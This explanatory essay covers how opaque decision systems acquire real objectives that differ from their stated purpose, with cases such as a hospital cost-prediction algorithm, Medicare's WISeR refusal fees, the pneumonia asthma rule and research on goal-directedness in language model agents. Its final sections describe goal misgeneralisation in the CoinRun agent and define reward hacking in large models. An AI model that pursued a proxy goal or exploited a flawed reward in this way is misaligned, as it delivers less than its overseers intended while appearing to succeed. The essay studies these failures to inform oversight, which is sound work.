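# Opaque decision systems and their real objectives: why oversight needs to know what an algorithm optimises

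## What a decision system's objective is, and what it means for it to be opaque

An algorithmic decision system is a computer program whose output decides, or helps an official decide, how an institution treats a person. Welfare offices use such programs to choose which claims to investigate, hospitals use them to pick patients for extra care, and courts use them to assess risk before trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure that over 60 per cent of the US population lives where judges consult a risk-assessment tool before trial. Most of these systems are learned, which means that engineers feed past records into a procedure that finds a formula to fit them, instead of writing out rules for what makes a claim suspicious.

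An authority that buys or builds a decision system states its purpose, but the computer works from a column of data, a formula and a cut-off. Different people choose these at different times, and the result may or may not serve the stated purpose. The question "What is the system's objective?" therefore has several possible answers, depending on whether one looks at the stated purpose, one of these choices or the result.

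### One town, from purpose to decision

An imaginary town receives 1,000 applications for a benefit and has enough inspectors to check 100 of them, so it uses a decision system to choose which ones. The system's *stated purpose*, what the town says it is for, is to find wrong payments. Councillors or senior managers choose a purpose like this, or a statute imposes it.

Real systems rarely have a purpose as simple as the town's. In 2023 Amsterdam piloted a similar system, called Smart Check, and then shelved it. In the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, under *Researchworthiness*, the city lists several aims: to prevent unjustified payments, to keep applicants from running up debts, to spare entitled residents a needless investigation, and to keep the benefit affordable. The city's internal documents were more specific. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that obtained them, writes in *Amsterdam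 spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that the city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and to reject a higher share of those it investigated.

A learning procedure needs a *target variable*, or label, which is the recorded quantity that the system learns to predict. Say the town has files on 20,000 past applications, and each file shows whether a caseworker flagged it for a check. The town's data scientist uses that flag as the label, with 1 for flagged and 0 for not. The flag is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters.

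It is less obvious who chooses the label than who sets the purpose. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) followed a project at a company that supplied sales leads to car dealers. They describe the step from goal to label as "a negotiated translation" between the business team and the data scientists, in which "lead quality" ended up as a credit score above 500. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan and Chancellor (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare, who balanced validity, simplicity, predictability, portability and resource requirements when choosing a label. If a label did badly on one criterion, for instance because it was hard to predict, they might replace it with another. Of the five criteria, only validity concerns whether the label matches the purpose. Software may now make some of these choices. *When Do LLMs Model the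 Right Target?* (2026) examines whether analyses produced by large language models (programs that generate text and code) separate the risk people ran under past decisions from the risk they would run under different ones.

With a label in hand, the town can use *supervised learning*, which means learning from examples that come with the right answer attached. Each past application is a list of inputs $x$ (income, rent, household size) together with its label $y$. Training starts from a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It compares the formula's outputs with the labels, nudges the parameters so that the mismatch shrinks, and repeats. The measure of mismatch is the *training objective*, the formula that training makes as small (or, for other methods, as large) as it can. For a yes-or-no label a common choice is

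$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,y_i \log \hat{R}(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\left(1-\hat{R}(x_i)\right)\right]$$

where $\hat{R}(x_i)$ is the score, between 0 and 1, for application $i$, and $n$ is the number of past applications. If a caseworker flagged an application and the score is 0.9, that case adds about 0.11 to the sum inside the average; if the score is 0.1, it adds about 2.30. An engineer chooses this formula, often by leaving the software's default in place. Wrong payments enter it only through the $y$'s.

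Training produces the *trained model*, a fixed formula that takes an application and returns a score. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the score estimates $R(x) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$, the probability that an application with these inputs carries the label. Engineers choose the inputs and the type of model, and the training procedure sets the parameters. Amsterdam used 15 inputs and an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up separate contributions from the inputs, so that a reader can see what each one added. Rotterdam's system, which Lighthouse Reports (2023) investigated, used 315 inputs.

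A *decision rule* turns a score into an action. The usual rule is to check an application if its score exceeds a threshold, $\hat{R}(x) > t$. An organisation can set $t$ according to its budget or to how harmful false alarms are relative to misses. The town uses its budget, so staff sort the 1,000 applications by score and take the top 100. The threshold is then the score at the boundary, say 0.20. If the top 100 have an average score of 0.45 and the scores are well calibrated, caseworkers would have flagged about 45 of them. If caseworkers flagged 7 per cent of applications in the past, a random draw of 100 would contain about seven such applications.

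Rotterdam used roughly this method between 2017 and 2021. Officials ranked every benefit recipient in the city and referred the top tenth for investigation. Amsterdam instead used a fixed threshold of 0.56. Managers should know which method their system uses, because a ranking keeps the number of checks steady while the threshold changes with the applicants, whereas a fixed threshold lets the workload vary.

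The last stage is the *human use* of the output. The town's inspectors look into the 100 applications, find, say, 40 wrong payments, and pass them to a caseworker who stops the money. Managers design this stage, and front-line staff carry it out with some freedom to depart from the design. In Amsterdam, an enforcement officer first judged whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a colleague then investigated, and a third employee, from the income department, made the decision. Income staff could also send an unflagged application for investigation.

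One model can serve quite different ends, depending on how it is used. Liu and colleagues point out that US courts use the same predictions of failure to appear in court both to inform detention before trial and to recommend supervised release, which may mean an electronic tag or help from a counsellor. The model alone therefore does not determine a deployed system's *real objective*, which is the goal that best accounts for its decisions, including those made in conditions unlike its training.

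### Two senses of "having" an objective

People say that a thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) opens with the old dispute over whether that is a figure of speech. On the view the paper traces to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we may attribute a goal to a system wherever doing so explains and predicts its behaviour, without assuming anything about its internal workings. The philosopher Jerry Fodor required an internal representation of the goal. So a system can have an objective in a *behavioural* sense, where the goal is the best summary of its behaviour, or in a *representational* sense, where something inside it represents the goal and guides its choices.

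*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes a related distinction between what a system is optimised to do and what it optimises for. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched through possible shapes for one that would, although the cap itself does no searching.

They also show that the behavioural sense can become trivial, because any object maximises the objective "score 1 for doing exactly what it does, and 0 otherwise". An objective in this sense is worth stating only when it is much shorter than a list of the system's decisions and still predicts new ones.

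Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a measurement only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. For example, a mouse that heads for the cheese in a maze might have the goal of eating that piece, eating any cheese, or staving off hunger. Each goal describes its run equally well, and there is no limit to the number of finer descriptions. The same problem arises in the town, where "pick what a caseworker would flag" and "pick applications with missing papers" might fit the same hundred choices. This is less of a problem for oversight than for theory, because a court or auditor usually has only a handful of specific objectives to compare, and they would lead to different people being checked in cases that somebody can examine.

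A fraud-scoring model has an objective only in the behavioural sense. Amsterdam's model added up contributions from 15 inputs and returned a number. It did not compare possible actions, and it contained no description of a wrong payment to judge them by. The training procedure used an objective to set the model's parameters, but as Hubinger and colleagues note of learned systems generally, the output no longer depends on that objective once training ends. Any intentions behind such a model are those of the people who chose the label and the threshold.

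The answer is less clear for other systems, and explaining why requires another training method, *reinforcement learning*, in which there are no right answers to copy. A program, called the agent, is in some *state*, takes an *action*, and receives a number called the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected return. The return is the sum of rewards over time, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In a maze, the states are squares, the actions are the four directions, and the reward might be 1 at the exit. A town that let a program choose each week's checks and used the euros recovered as its reward would be doing reinforcement learning.

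Developers train language models partly in this way and then use them to build agents, which are programs where the model picks one action after another to carry out a task. Researchers have run experiments on whether such an agent has an objective in the representational sense, but the question is still open.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, told the model GPT-OSS-20B to walk to a goal square on a grid. On average, 97 per cent of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the agent picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. "Reach the goal square" was therefore a good but incomplete summary of its behaviour. The researchers also trained small classifiers,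 called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity, and recovered a blurred map with the goal in roughly the right place. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid, 58 per cent on average were correct on the blurred one, which suggests a poor map more than a missing goal. Edits to single layers of the network had no effect in preliminary tests, and the researchers leave open whether the map steers the agent.

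Sen Sharma and colleagues did find a causal link, in a narrower setting. They gave a coding model a list of small tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes, and located 122 attention heads (components that carry information from earlier text to the current position) whose output encodes the next task. A description read from these heads three tokens (word fragments) before the model began the code matched the coming step over 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers transplanted the encoding into a program in another language, the model carried out the same step there, using different code, in about 87 per cent of trials. However, the encoding does not stay steady while the model works. According to the researchers, the model keeps recomputing the sub-goal from the prompt and the code so far. This counts as having a goal under Fodor's conditions, but not under a theory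 that requires a single state lasting until the job is finished. The sub-goals in these main experiments were also ones the user had typed in, not aims of the model's own.

### How, what, and whether it should

Reviewers of a decision may want to know how the system reached it, what the system is optimising, or whether that objective is lawful or good. Discussions of "black boxes" tend to treat these as one question. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, separates the first two using a scheme that David Marr devised for cognitive science in 1982. Marr distinguished what a system computes and why, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries it out. Zednik argues that different stakeholders need answers at different levels. None of Marr's levels covers whether the computation is worthwhile or legal.

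In the town, an applicant's file scores 0.62 and ranks in the top 100. An analyst examines the model and reports that a missing payslip and a recent change of address account for most of the score. This fully and correctly explains how the system reached its output. Suppose a neighbouring town trained its model on the label "an inspector found the payment to be wrong" instead. That model could give the same file the same score, with the same contributions from the payslip and the address. The two explanations would be identical, even though one model reproduces caseworkers' suspicions and the other reproduces inspectors' findings. To tell the models apart, an analyst would need the training records or many files on which suspicions and findings differ.

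Conversely, with a large neural network, the town might have perfect records of the label and training objective and still be unable to explain why this file got 0.62.

Neither answer would settle whether the council may investigate people because they moved house, or whether it should prioritise the most frequent errors or the largest sums. Investigators in Amsterdam could demand bank statements and visit people's homes. How much of this to impose, and on whom, is a legal and political question that inspecting the model cannot resolve.

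*Opacity* means that the people who must review a decision cannot find out what produced it. A *rationale* is the reasons someone gives for a decision, which may not be the reasons that produced it. A letter telling the applicant that "your income details were incomplete" gives a rationale, even if the change of address was the main cause of the decision. A system can be transparent on one question and opaque on another. Amsterdam designed Smart Check so that staff could see which data had led to each flag. But the flag meant "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted to Lighthouse Reports that its staff's labelling of past cases had been open to subjective interpretation.

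## How a stated purpose becomes a training target

The town changed its model's goal from "find wrong payments" to "find what a caseworker would flag" when it chose caseworkers' flags as the training labels, before any training took place. The goal can also change when people decide which old files count as evidence, how bad a missed error is compared with a needless investigation, and which consequences to leave out. If the town hires a company to run the system, the contract also determines what the company is paid for. None of this requires a bug, because a training procedure that works perfectly will reproduce these choices.

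### Predicting cost instead of need

A well-documented case of a label replacing a purpose comes from American hospitals. Many run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

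The study used a large academic hospital's records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 primary care patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The software scored each patient every year. It automatically marked patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

Black patients were sicker on average than White patients with the same score, although the two groups should have been about equally ill if the score measured need. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

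Outside researchers usually have to stop there, because they see only a commercial system's outputs. Obermeyer and colleagues also had the inputs and knew the training objective. The software used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, and was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. When the researchers compared the scores with actual spending, they found almost no racial disparity by that measure. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

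The disparity arose because, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, childcare, distrust of doctors, and doctors' own perceptions of Black patients. Because of this spending gap, an accurate forecast of spending understates how ill Black patients are, and making the forecast more accurate would not help.

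Cost had replaced the programme's purpose in two steps. The programme is meant for the patients who would benefit most from it, so selecting them requires estimating what it would change for each patient. Health systems instead assume that the sickest patients benefit most, which turns the task into predicting need. The manufacturer then measured need by cost. This was a reasonable choice, because the programme aims partly to save money, claims data record costs well, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction to evaluate the ten most widely used algorithms.

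To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same data with the same method, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
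| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness therefore nearly doubled the share of Black patients, from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent. The abstract gives a much larger change, from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, which none of the retrained models came near. That figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation measures the disparity in the original scores.

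Doctors had the final say on enrolment but changed little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Drawing the same number at random from each score band would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9 per cent.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. These results come from the company's data, not from hospitals using the new version. When the paper appeared, the researchers and the manufacturer were still working on a label for a future release. A few months later, Kusner and Loftus (2020),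 in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, used the case to argue that developers should map what causes the quantities they record. For instance, developers who predict need from cost without data on access to care should work out how access affects cost.

### Cases that nobody checked

Suppose the town replaces the caseworkers' flags with a new label, "an inspector found an error". This seems much closer to the stated purpose, but a file can only get the label if an inspector opened it. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. It also occurs in courts, where a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have come back for trial.

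A small calculation shows what can go wrong. The town has 1,000 past applications, 500 from group A and 500 from group B (say, two districts). In each group 50 are wrong, so the true error rate is 10 per cent in both. Past staff investigated 40 per cent of A and 80 per cent of B. They picked files at random within each group and found every error in the files they opened. The number of recorded errors is the number of applications, times the share investigated, times the true error rate:

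$$A:\; 500 \times 0.4 \times 0.1 = 20 \qquad\qquad B:\; 500 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 = 40$$

The data scientist gives every other file the label 0, including the 400 that nobody opened. Group B then appears to have an error rate of 8 per cent, and group A 4 per cent. If the model has no other useful inputs, it scores everyone in B above everyone in A. When 1,000 new applications arrive with the same make-up, the town uses all 100 of its checks on group B.

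Those checks find about 10 errors, the same total as an even split, which would find about 5 in each group. The hit rate is 10 per cent either way, so a manager who watches it has no reason to suspect the model. Yet all 50 errors in A go undetected, while 90 people in B with correct applications, one in five of that group's correct applicants, face an investigation. No correct applicants in A are investigated, whereas an even split would have investigated one in ten in each group.

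Retraining widens the apparent gap between A and B. If the town adds the new results to its records in the same way, A has 20 recorded errors per 1,000 files and B has 50. B now looks two and a half times as error-prone as A, up from twice, although nothing about the applicants has changed.

In this example, the town can easily correct the comparison by dividing errors by files investigated, which gives 10 per cent for both A (20 out of 200) and B (40 out of 400). This works only because staff chose files at random within each group. Had they followed hunches, the files they opened would differ from the rest in ways the records don't show, and the town would have to investigate some applications at random to find what it had missed. Inspectors would then have to spend time on files that look fine and inconvenience the people who submitted them.

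Real records often have this flaw. Obermeyer and colleagues note that policing algorithms predict measured crime, which partly reflects how closely police watch particular groups.

### What the formula leaves out

A label can be accurate and complete but still cover only part of what the decision-maker cares about. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, which compared New York City judges with an algorithm that predicted whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. A judge deciding on release may also care about violent crime or racial inequity. If researchers score the judge and the algorithm on missed court dates alone, the algorithm can do better simply because the judge was also pursuing other aims. Kleinberg and colleagues call this *omitted-payoff bias*, where a "payoff" is any consequence that matters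 to the decision.

The researchers tested this objection by looking at other outcomes. In their simulations, the algorithm's choices also reduced every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, and could do so while narrowing racial disparities. This reasonably answers the objection for those outcomes, but researchers can't run the same test on consequences that no one records, such as what a week in jail does to a defendant's family.

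The town's yes-or-no label has a version of this problem because it ignores the size of an error. The model ranks an application with a 40 per cent chance of a €100 error above one with a 10 per cent chance of a €5,000 error. The expected loss is €40 on the first and €500 on the second, so a town that mainly wants its money back should check the second. Including the amounts in the label would fix that but still leave out the distress of a home visit. Sometimes the aims were never settled. Liu and colleagues describe research on housing vouchers in which the official priority categories mixed local ties, health needs and old ideas about the "deserving poor". A developer who had to pick one label for such a scheme would be making a policy decision.

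### The price of a mistake

A threshold also implies a judgement about harm. Let $c_F$ be the harm of a needless check, $c_M$ the harm of missing a wrong payment, and $p$ the probability that a given application is wrong. A check is worth making if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the harm it is likely to do:

$$p\,c_M > (1-p)\,c_F \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}$$

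The threshold should be 0.5 if a miss and a needless check are equally bad, and 0.2 if a miss is four times as bad.

The town never made this comparison. It could afford 100 checks, and the score at the boundary was 0.20. If the scores are treated as probabilities of a wrong payment, the town is acting as though missing a wrong payment were four times as bad as making a needless check. If the council doubled the inspection budget, the threshold would fall and the implied ratio would rise, even though nobody had changed their mind about the harm.

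An engineer can also put the ratio into the training objective, by counting each past error $w$ times. The model's score for an application then moves from $p$ towards

$$\frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

With $w = 4$, an application with a 20 per cent chance of being wrong scores 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 on the weighted scores selects the same people as a threshold of 0.2 on the ordinary ones. A reviewer who looked only at the threshold would wrongly conclude that the town regarded the two mistakes as equally bad.

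Hospitals face the same trade-off with warning systems. Liu and colleagues cite an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model raised alerts on 18 per cent of all hospitalised patients and still missed 67 per cent of those with sepsis. Lowering the alert threshold would catch more cases but produce more alerts, and staff who see too many tend to stop responding. The purpose "detect sepsis" is clear enough, but it doesn't specify where to set the threshold.

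### What the contractor earns money for

Public bodies often hire a company to run a decision system, and the payment terms can give the company an aim of its own. A current example is a trial in Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a six-year trial in six states. It covers selected treatments, such as epidural steroid injections and implanted nerve stimulators. Before giving one, a doctor can ask for approval from a private company, which reviews the request using artificial intelligence and human clinicians. If the doctor goes ahead without asking, the company reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

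In its announcement, CMS (2025) said the scheme's purpose was to help ensure that patients receive "safe, effective, and necessary care". The case for the scheme is serious. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which rewards them for doing more. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that a quarter of US health spending is waste. The agency also points to an earlier approval scheme for repeat ambulance journeys, where an evaluation found no rise in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

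The companies earn money from refusals. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide*, the fee for a refused request is

$$\text{fee} = 0.25 \times B \times (1-d) \times q$$

Here $B$ is what Medicare typically spends in that area when a patient has the treatment, $d$ is the share of such claims that Medicare's existing contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, and $q$ adjusts for the company's quality score. Suppose the treatment typically costs $10,000, the 2025 denial rate was 3 per cent and the company loses nothing for quality. The company then earns $2,425 for a refusal and nothing for an approval, and it bears the cost of processing the request in both cases.

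CMS requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal. Doctors may resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to speak to a clinician. The company gets at most one fee for the same patient, treatment and provider within 120 days. It gets no fee if a resubmission in that period succeeds, and it can lose the fee later if an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions, cuts fees for inaccuracy or delay, and can expel a company from the scheme.

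Critics object to how the companies are paid. The Contrarian's opinion piece *The Algorithm Said No* describes them as "paid from the savings their denials produce". Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, contrasts them with Medicare's regular contractors, which CMS pays for the cost of their reviews. Critics also doubt that the clinicians are enough of a safeguard. They expect busy reviewers to defer to the software, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

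CMS answers in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that the terms discourage wrongful refusals, because a company that refuses carelessly must handle the resubmissions at its own expense and loses the fee if the refusal doesn't stand. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports that Cohere Health, the company handling Texas, says its technology only automates approvals and never denies care. The same critical newsletter cites an official estimate that 62 per cent of Texas requests were approved at the first attempt.

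CMS's answer works well for refusals that somebody contests, but less well when the doctor gives up or the patient goes without. The company then keeps its fee even if the refusal was wrong, unless an audit catches the mistake. The fee also rises with the price of the treatment, so refusing a $10,000 procedure earns twenty times as much as refusing a $500 one, regardless of how much either would have helped the patient. A doctor with at least 10 requests and a 90 per cent approval rate becomes exempt from review, and the company can then earn no more fees from that doctor's requests. The company itself makes the decisions that count towards this exemption. CMS recognised the general danger from the start, describing the quality adjustment as critical for "minimizing any adverse incentives".

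An incentive does not show what the companies or their software actually do, and the evidence so far is ambiguous. Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing decision letters and, in Washington state, "denial patterns that raise questions". Two companies blamed technical trouble or a rushed start in their replies, and Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the scheme by suing CMS. Writing for the group, Cohen (2026) argues in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that they show widespread delays and denials and reports of patient harm.

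A research letter in the medical journal JAMA, summarised by TechTarget, found that use of the targeted treatments fell by about 20 per cent in the six states compared with the rest of the country. Use would fall whether the companies refused only wasteful treatments or refused whatever they could get away with. To tell which happened, independent clinicians would have to check a random sample of refusals against Medicare's coverage rules, including refusals that doctors never challenged. Even that sample would miss patients whose doctors were put off by the paperwork and never requested approval.

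## How a trained system can end up pursuing something else

The trained model may follow the wrong rule even if the town's label matches its purpose, the town knows the true outcome for every past file, and its formula weighs the two kinds of mistake as the council would. Past files seldom contain every combination of circumstances that turns up later, so several rules can fit them equally well.

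### Two rules that fit the same files

The town wants a model that picks out applications with no payslip. It has 200 past applications, and staff have correctly labelled the 40 that lack one. All 40 came on paper, because the town's website rejects a form until the applicant uploads a payslip, and none of the other 160 did. On these applications, a model that flags paper forms therefore selects the same files and gets the same score as one that flags missing payslips.

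More generally, take any two rules $f$ and $g$ that give the same output on every training input, so that $f(x_i) = g(x_i)$ for every $i$ from 1 to $n$. If $\ell$ is the penalty for a single file, then

$$L(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\left(f(x_i), y_i\right) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\left(g(x_i), y_i\right) = L(g)$$

Both rules have the same loss whatever the labels are, even if every label is correct. Testing the model on files held back from training doesn't distinguish the rules either, because if the town sets aside 50 of the 200 files, the paper forms among those 50 are again exactly the ones without a payslip.

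The next year the town launches a website that accepts incomplete forms, and counter staff start checking that paper forms are complete before accepting them. Of 200 new applications, 100 are complete paper forms and 100 are incomplete online forms. The payslip rule flags the 100 incomplete applications and so classifies all 200 correctly, while the paper rule flags the 100 complete ones and gets all 200 wrong.

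A real model could also land somewhere between the two. Let $m$ be 1 if the payslip is missing and $p$ be 1 if the form came on paper. A common type of model, logistic regression, computes

$$\hat{R} = \sigma(b + w_m m + w_p p)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and training sets $b$ and the two weights. In the old files $m$ always equals $p$, so the loss depends only on the sum $w_m + w_p$. Say training stops at $b = -3$ and a sum of 6. The old paper forms then score 0.95 and the old online forms 0.05, however the 6 divides between the weights. But a new incomplete online application scores 0.95 if all the weight is on the payslip, 0.05 if it is all on paper, and 0.50 if the split is even.

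The split depends on technical details, such as the weights' starting values. Many engineers also penalise large weights, usually by the sum of their squares, which favours an even split. That penalty can affect who gets investigated, though hardly anyone would think of it that way.

### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known case of a model learning a dangerous rule, from a medical project of the mid-1990s. The researchers compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, which on one dataset had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived,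 so guessing gives 0.5. A less accurate method produced rules that people could read, and one of these rules gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death.

Asthma patients with pneumonia really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had relied on the prediction of low risk to send them home, they would have lost the treatment that kept their risk low.

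The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in the neural networks, such as removing asthma from the inputs. They rejected the networks anyway, because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant patients also received aggressive care, for instance, a network might have treated pregnancy as protective. They used logistic regression instead, where a researcher could change the weight on asthma.

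Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on 14,199 patients from the same project, about 11 per cent of whom had died. Like Amsterdam's model, it adds up contributions from its inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843 on the same data. In this model too, asthma lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explains the last two as well. A doctor could see each contribution on a graph and delete or redraw it.

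More records of the same kind would not have corrected the asthma rule, because the rule was true of the patients in them. Caruana (2022) points out that the unedited model suits a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know how patients fare under the care they usually get, whereas a doctor deciding on admission needs to know how they would fare without it. The payslip problem is easier to fix, because the correct rule fits the old files as well as the wrong one does, and a few incomplete online applications would distinguish the two.

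### Fifty copies of one model

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguished structural failure from underspecification and tested for the difference. The pneumonia case is what they call a structural failure, because the most accurate model on the hospital's records has to use the misleading pattern. They call a training process *underspecified* if it could return many models that do about equally well on data like the training data but may behave differently elsewhere.

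Models trained in the same way should fail in the same way if the data force a bad rule on them, but may fail differently if the data leave the rule open. The researchers therefore trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. All the copies did badly on the pixelated images, but some did much worse than others, and their ordinary test scores barely predicted which.

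They found similar variation in systems meant for practical use. Ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. They also trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are, and all did about equally well on the standard test, where their correlations with human judgements ranged from 0.87 to 0.90. They then tested whether each version rated a sentence about a doctor, for example, as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The correlation between these ratings and women's actual share of each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some versions relied on gender far more than others.

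One of their simpler examples has the same mathematics as the payslip weights. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of roughly $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ measures how fast the disease spreads and $D$ is how long people stay infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, so many pairs of $\beta$ and $D$ fit the counts equally well yet predict peaks that are orders of magnitude apart.

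D'Amour and colleagues connect their results to *shortcut learning*, Geirhos and colleagues' term for when a model relies on a feature that works in the training data but is not part of the intended solution. The paper form in the town example is such a feature.

Retraining with new seeds is an easy check that an authority could ask a supplier to run. However, it gives only a lower bound on what the data left open. If "paper" is much easier to detect in a scanned file than "no payslip", all 50 copies may learn the paper rule, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring. The town also needs *stress tests*, which use cases chosen because the intended rule and a suspected shortcut give different results.

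### The agent that ran past the coin

A classifier that takes a shortcut mislabels things. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when an agent that takes many actions in a row has the same problem. They used CoinRun, a simple video game where a character starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10, for reaching the coin. The training levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

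The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and crossed obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. An agent trained on a reward $R$ earns little $R$ in new conditions because it acts competently as though it were maximising some other reward $R'$. Unlike the hospital software's cost label, the reward in CoinRun correctly described what the researchers wanted, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in training.

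A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), shows that the coin had little effect on the agent's behaviour. The paper's standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline that did not aim for it. An agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

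Langosco and colleagues got much better results from more varied training, even when only 2 per cent of training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could collect coins anywhere in the level. The problem was harder to fix in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in the top right corner, then widened the area in which the cheese could appear. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until that area was quite large. Developers also have to know what to vary. The town would think of collecting incomplete online forms only if it already suspected the paper ones.

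When the training data fit more than one rule, quirks of the model and the training method determine which one an agent learns. In another maze, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Nothing in training made colour more important than shape, but the agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time.

### Reward hacking

In *reward hacking*, a system earns a high reward because the reward is flawed, whereas the CoinRun agent had a correct reward and earned little of it once the coin moved. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as training that makes a model favour answers that raise the training reward $\tilde{r}(x,y)$ but lower the true quality $r^*(x,y)$, where $x$ is the request and $y$ is the answer. The survey treats this as an instance of Goodhart's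 law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

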